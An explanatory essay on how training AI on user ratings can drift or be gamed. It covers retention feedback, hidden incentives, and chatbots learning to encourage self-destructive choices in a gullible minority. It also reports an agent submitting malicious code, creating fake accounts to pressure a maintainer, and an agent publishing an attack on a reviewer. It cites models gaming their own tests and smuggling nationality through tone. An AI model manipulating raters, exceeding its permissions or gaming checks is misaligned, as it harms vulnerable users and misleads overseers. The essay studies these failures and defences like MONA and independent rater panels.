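One of their examples is easy to adapt to a chatbot. Suppose one group of users wants very brief answers, at −1 on a scale of length, and the other wants very detailed ones, at +1. Each person's loss is the squared distance between what they want and what they get, and the share of each group that stays is e^(−loss). Ordinary training puts the chatbot at the average of what its users want. If the groups are the same size, that average is 0, so everyone has a loss of 1 and 37% of each group stays.

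If the first group is instead 1% larger than usual and the second 1% smaller, the chatbot moves to −0.01, which lowers the first group's loss by about 2% and raises the second's by about 2%. Among the people who stay, the imbalance is about 3%. Those people make up only 37% of a normal group, and the newcomers are evenly split, so the overall imbalance is 3% × 0.37, or 1.1%. The imbalance has grown by a tenth in one round, and it keeps growing until the chatbot serves only one group, even though the groups started out almost equal and nobody intended to favour either.

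This doesn't always happen. If people left twice as readily, so that only 14% stayed from one round to the next, the imbalance would fade because newcomers would outweigh it.

Hashimoto and colleagues propose distributionally robust optimisation as a remedy, which trains the system for the worst case among many possible mixtures of users. In practice, it leaves out everyone whose loss is below a threshold η and minimises the average of (loss − η)² for the rest. If η is 0.5, a user with a loss of 4 has seven times as much influence on training as one with a loss of 1. The developer doesn't need to know who belongs to which group.

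To test this, researchers had 1,000 crowdworkers retype tweets using autocomplete systems trained on different mixtures of African-American and Standard American English. The workers reported how satisfied they were and whether they would keep using the system, and the researchers used the answers to simulate what would happen over time. With the robust method, median satisfaction in the minority group rose from 3.7 to 4.0 out of 5 and retention rose from 70% to 85%, while the majority group did slightly worse. However, the researchers did not observe whether workers kept using the system, and they assigned workers to a dialect instead of recruiting people who spoke it.

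The method also rests on a contested moral judgement. In a variant of the example where 90% of users want brief answers and 10% want detailed ones, it settles close to the middle, so the 10% have about as much influence as the 90%. Hashimoto and colleagues justify this with John Rawls's principle of doing the best for whoever is worst off, and acknowledge the standard objections to it. They also point out a conflict with defences against dishonest raters. A group of saboteurs has high losses, so it looks just like a badly served minority, and a method that protects the minority will also give weight to the saboteurs.

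It is hard to tell how much retention distorts the ratings of real chatbots. Meta found that people who gave more hearts were more likely to return, which is consistent with the theory but doesn't show how much the average rating changed because people left.

### Learners that gain by changing their users

A retrained system can lose a group of users by accident. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, asked when a learning algorithm would drive users away because losing them improves its score. Auto-induced distributional shift is their term for a change in an algorithm's data caused by the algorithm's own behaviour. It can be harmless or even intended, as when a collision alarm leads to fewer collisions. It is a problem when, for example, a news recommender scored on predicting clicks raises its score by driving away readers whose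 clicks are hard to predict.

Krueger and colleagues distinguish between an incentive that is present, meaning the behaviour would raise the score, and one that is revealed, meaning the algorithm would learn the behaviour given enough capacity and training. They call an incentive hidden if it is present but not revealed. The recommender's incentive to drive readers away might stay hidden if training counted only the current click.

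"Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift" presents two small "unit tests" for hidden incentives. One is a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which the algorithm plays against its own previous move. Defecting always earns 0.5 more than cooperating in the current round, but it lowers the next round's reward by 1. The algorithm is supposed to maximise only its current reward, so it passes if it defects. Cooperating means giving up reward now to improve later conditions, as a chatbot would if it irritated its critics this month to get better ratings next month.

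Simple algorithms passed the test, but many failed once the researchers added population-based training, which runs several copies of an algorithm and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. A copy that has been cooperating has better conditions when the copies are compared, so it scores well and is copied more. Larger populations failed more often. Some failed even when the copies were compared after every round, probably because a copy that cooperates in one round usually cooperated in the previous round too. Q-learning, a standard algorithm, also failed in three of five runs without population-based training.

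They then simulated a news recommender whose users become more loyal if they like the top article and less loyal if they don't. Population-based training made the recommender more accurate sooner, but it also made the mix of users change faster and users' interests change faster and further. After a few hundred steps, one type of user typically dominated. They built these shifts into the simulation, so it shows only that the training method can speed them up and gives little evidence of how large they are on a real news site.

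The proposed remedy, context swapping, moves each copy of the algorithm to a different copy of the environment after every step. If a copy gives up reward to improve its environment, a competing copy gets the benefit. In the unit tests, this brought failures close to the level of the simple algorithms, except in some small populations with very frequent comparisons. It didn't work well in the news simulation. One likely reason is that users there drifted even under ordinary training, and removing the incentive to change users can't prevent drift that happens without it.

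Companies do something similar to population-based training when they test several versions of a chatbot and keep the one with the best ratings. Suppose 1,000 fans and 1,000 critics try each of two versions. With version A, fans approve 90% of the time, critics approve 40% of the time, and everyone stays, so average approval is 65%. With version B, fans still approve 90% of the time, but critics approve only 30% of the time and half of them leave. Average approval among the remaining users is 70%, so the company keeps B, although it is no better for fans and worse for critics. Neither version had to plan this, because the company's choice rewarded B for driving critics away.

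### Targeting people who are easy to mislead

An AI can also raise its ratings without changing who is in the pool, if it learns which raters will approve of bad behaviour. The incentive to do this is more direct than the incentive to change the pool, because the reward comes right after the answer.

Suppose 2% of a chatbot's users want encouragement to do something self-destructive. They approve of sensible advice 20% of the time and of encouragement 90% of the time. The other 98% approve of sensible advice 80% of the time and of encouragement 5% of the time.

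| Policy | Average approval |
|---|---|
| Sensible advice for everyone | 78.8% |
| Encouragement for everyone | 6.7% |
| Encouragement only for the 2% | 80.2% |

Sensible advice scores much higher when the chatbot can't tell the two kinds of user apart. If it can, the highest-scoring policy is to mislead the 2%. The gain is only 1.4 points, so a developer who watched the average would have little reason to investigate.

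Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) found in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* that training can produce this policy. They repeatedly trained a small Llama model on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users, using KTO, the method used in most of the MIT team's tests. In conversations resembling therapy, some users wanted support for things like drug use or violence, and a "gameable" minority rewarded the chatbot for giving it. Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the model learned to encourage those users while giving the others appropriate advice. It scored nearly the same as the original model on standard benchmarks for flattery and toxicity.

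Two obvious remedies did poorly. Adding safety examples hardly reduced the harmful behaviour, even when they made up three quarters of the training data, but it did improve the benchmark scores, which could mislead a developer. Using another AI model to remove harmful conversations before training helped in some settings. In a ticket-booking setting, it stopped the chatbot from lying that a failed booking had gone through, but the chatbot learned to talk people out of booking instead. When the trained therapy model could reason in private before answering, it nearly always justified its harmful advice as good for the user, so reading its reasoning would not have been a reliable check either.

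Paid raters are less exposed to this, because the model usually knows nothing about the person who will judge its answer and can only learn tricks that work on raters in general. That doesn't apply when raters hold the conversations themselves, as they did in Anthropic's early work. Flattery like GPT-4o's works without being tailored to individuals, because many users like it.

The study's obvious weakness is that language models played the users. The researchers wrote the gameable users to seem gullible or dependent, though targeting also emerged when the model wasn't told that they were gullible. Williams and colleagues argue that the result matters as long as a small minority of real people sometimes reward harmful answers, which seems very plausible. They also cite work by Wen and others in which RLHF made models better at persuading human evaluators that wrong answers were right.

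*The Customer Never Sees the Goal* (Jiang, Li et al., 2026) tested whether 15 models would exploit a weakness a customer had disclosed. In one scenario, an airline customer who says money is extremely tight asks whether to take a $150 voucher or a $420 refund. With no special instructions, the model recommended the refund in all 20 trials. When given hidden instructions to promote the voucher, it cited the customer's tight budget as a reason to take it.

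Fourteen of the models pushed the business's goal, and 12 used the customer's distress or lack of money to do it. Among the nine open models, openly instructing the model to push the goal increased this exploitation by 10.4 percentage points more for customers short of money than for otherwise identical customers who said money wasn't an issue. The difference was 6.7 points for anxious customers. OpenAI's GPT-6.1-sol was the exception, promoting the business's goal in at most 2.1% of its replies, so this behaviour isn't inevitable.

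Instructions caused the exploitation in this study, not training on ratings. But the study shows that most of these models can already identify a vulnerable person from one sentence and use that information, which targeting requires. The study also gives another reason to doubt AI filters. On a test where guessing would be right half the time, general-purpose AI judges averaged at most 62% accuracy at recognising exploitative replies. Detectors trained for this task reached 79%, but they did worse on kinds of vulnerability absent from their training data.

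Researchers have also begun to measure AI manipulation of real people. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) reports experiments in the United States, Britain and India that measured how conversations about public policy, finance and health changed what people believed and did. Jiang and colleagues describe a 2026 study by Sabour and others in which advisers based on GPT-4o had a hidden objective. The odds that people chose the worse option rose five- to eightfold, yet they still rated the advisers as helpful. Training on such ratings would have rewarded the manipulation. None of these later studies trained a model on real users' ratings to see whether it would learn to target some users, so the evidence for that part of the 2024 result still comes from simulation.

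### Agents that invent supporters

The closest documented case of an AI inventing people to win approval occurred during a hacking test in July 2026. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports that Anthropic's Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer, the person who decides which changes to accept. The attempt failed, and AISI says it caused no real-world harm.

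AISI was testing the models under deliberately permissive conditions. AISI's *Incident Report* says the models had open internet access and that testers had turned off some safety filters. According to AISI figures quoted by Cyber Daily, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs, and 17 of the 19 came from Mythos 5.

One defence of the model is that it thought the maintainer was part of the test. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, reran the scenario in simulation and found that the model often did think this, but for invalid reasons. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. They found similar results in other companies' models.

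In another case, an agent pressured a reviewer without inventing anyone. In The Shamblog's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026), a volunteer maintainer of matplotlib, a popular graphing tool, describes rejecting an AI agent's code because the project requires a human who understands each change. The agent then published an article attacking the maintainer's character. The maintainer believes the agent acted autonomously, though nobody knew at the time who was running it.

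AI systems also run fake accounts on a much larger scale, but for purposes set by people. The Jerusalem Post's *NYT*, a summary of a 2026 *New York Times* investigation, reports that groups in China, Iran and Israel used AI to operate thousands of autonomous social media accounts.

In these cases, agents tried to get their code accepted or were used by people who wanted to influence public debate. None of the cases concerns an agent's own training, and no publicly documented agent seems to have recruited, excluded or invented raters to change its own reward. X's Community Writer deletes notes before most volunteers can judge them, but it follows a rule its developers wrote.

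Still, the AISI case makes such behaviour easier to imagine. The agent needed a person's approval to reach its goal, and it tried to manufacture support. Nothing suggests that anyone had trained it to do this with software maintainers in particular. An agent that can plan may therefore try to change the pool of raters without having been rewarded for it in training, as long as it knows how people will judge its work and can reach them.

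### Approval before the outcome

One safeguard is to reward an action only for how good it looks in advance, ignoring its results. Christiano's approval-directed agent worked like this, and Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) turned a similar idea into a training method, MONA ("myopic optimization with non-myopic approval"), and tested it.

Ordinary reinforcement learning credits each action with its immediate reward and all the rewards that follow. MONA credits it only with

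$$r^I + r^A$$

where r^I is the immediate reward and r^A is an overseer's judgment of how useful the action will be later. The overseer makes that judgment without seeing what happens. Say that irritating its critics costs a chatbot 2 points of approval this month but earns it 10 points later, once they have gone. Ordinary reinforcement learning credits the behaviour with 8 points. Under MONA it gets −2 plus whatever the overseer thinks of driving critics away, which is presumably not much.

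Farquhar and colleagues tested MONA on tasks in which an early step can corrupt a later reward. In one, a model wrote tests for a computer program and then wrote the program. With ordinary training, it learned to write tests that were correct but so simple that almost any program would pass. The MONA model earned less reward but wrote programs that did better on a separate set of good tests. In another task, a model summarised loan applications without mentioning nationality and then decided on them from the summaries alone. With ordinary training, but not with MONA, it learned to convey nationality through tone, describing identical finances more harshly for an English applicant than for a Welsh one.

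The method stops working if approval depends on outcomes. When the researchers based approval on how well a fixed copy of the model completed the loan task, the smuggling came back. A developer who set r^A by checking next month's ratings would likewise bring back the incentive to drive critics away.

MONA doesn't prevent tricks that work in a single step. Farquhar and colleagues say it can't fix flattery, and the model still has an incentive to mislead whoever is giving approval now, so MONA wouldn't prevent the targeting that Williams and colleagues found. It also doesn't keep dissatisfied users from leaving. It removes only the incentive that comes from training, so an agent might still recruit raters for reasons of its own. Krueger and colleagues' results suggest another gap. Their algorithms were also supposed to maximise only the current reward, but selection between copies revealed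 the longer-term incentive. A company that trained several MONA models and kept the one with the best ratings a month later could run into the same problem.

MONA can also reduce performance, because a model can't learn a brilliant long-term strategy that its overseer fails to appreciate. Farquhar and colleagues developed it for future AI whose plans people can't reliably evaluate. For current systems, they prefer closer monitoring. An agent that invents supporters for its own code is at least a reason to reconsider that advice, which dates from January 2025.

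### Fixed panels and missing users

For users who leave, a simpler check is to have the same panel of people rate every version of the model. If half the panel came from each group in the first example, the panel's average would still be 65% after a year, while the users' average would have risen to 84%. The developer could tell from the 19-point gap that the mix of users had changed and the chatbot hadn't.

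Panels also lose members. A panel that loses 2% of its members a month will have lost more than a fifth of them after a year, and if the bored or annoyed ones leave first, the panel will have the same problem it was meant to detect. The organiser can replace each person who leaves with someone similar, but if that is the only change, the panel will stop resembling the public as new kinds of people start using chatbots.

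A panel is much worse at detecting targeting. If 2% of people are susceptible, a panel of 100 would contain about two of them, so its average rating would barely change. The developer would do better to look for susceptible people, or to have the panel read conversations in which users seem vulnerable.

Developers can also count the people who left, most crudely by treating every missing user as someone who disapproves. In the comparison of two versions, this gives version A 65% and version B 52.5%, which correctly ranks A higher. Over a longer period, this method understates approval, because people also stop using a chatbot when they change jobs or finish a degree. In the first example, it would put approval at 26% after a year, although nobody's opinion had changed.

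A less drastic correction is to reweight the remaining users. After twelve months, each member of the first group would count as 1.9 original users and each member of the second as 14.6, which restores the average to 65%. But the result would be only as precise as about 240 equally weighted ratings. The 69 people left in the second group would probably be its least dissatisfied members, so the corrected figure would still be too high. Once a group has disappeared, neither reweighting nor Hashimoto and colleagues' method can help. Asking a random sample of former users why they left is slower but avoids most of these problems if enough of them answer.

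### Keeping the choice of raters away from the agent

The most direct safeguard against an agent that recruits or invents raters is to give it no say in who rates. A separate system can pick raters at random from verified accounts after the agent finishes its work, and can hide their identities from it. The agent then can't befriend or threaten them in advance, and its fake accounts can't be picked unless they pass the same verification as everyone else's.

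Some software teams already use a version of this rule. GitHub, a code-hosting service, has an AI agent called Copilot that can propose changes to a project's code. On projects that require approvals, the person who asked Copilot for a change can approve it, but that approval doesn't count towards the required number, so somebody else has to agree. The rule is for accepting code rather than training an AI, but a developer could apply it to ratings by not counting those from people the agent has been working with.

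The AISI incident shows why such a rule helps but isn't sufficient. The fake accounts could argue for the code, but only the maintainer could decide whether to accept it. They could still have persuaded a busier or more trusting maintainer, so raters also need protection from outside messages about the work they are judging, and some way to report pressure.

Chatbot users are harder to separate from the model because the people rating it have just been talking to it. Comparing their ratings with an outside panel's can help expose fake accounts, and could also reveal conversations that only the user liked. Using these disagreements to investigate the model is probably safer than using them to filter its training data, because the ticket-booking chatbot learned to get around its filter.
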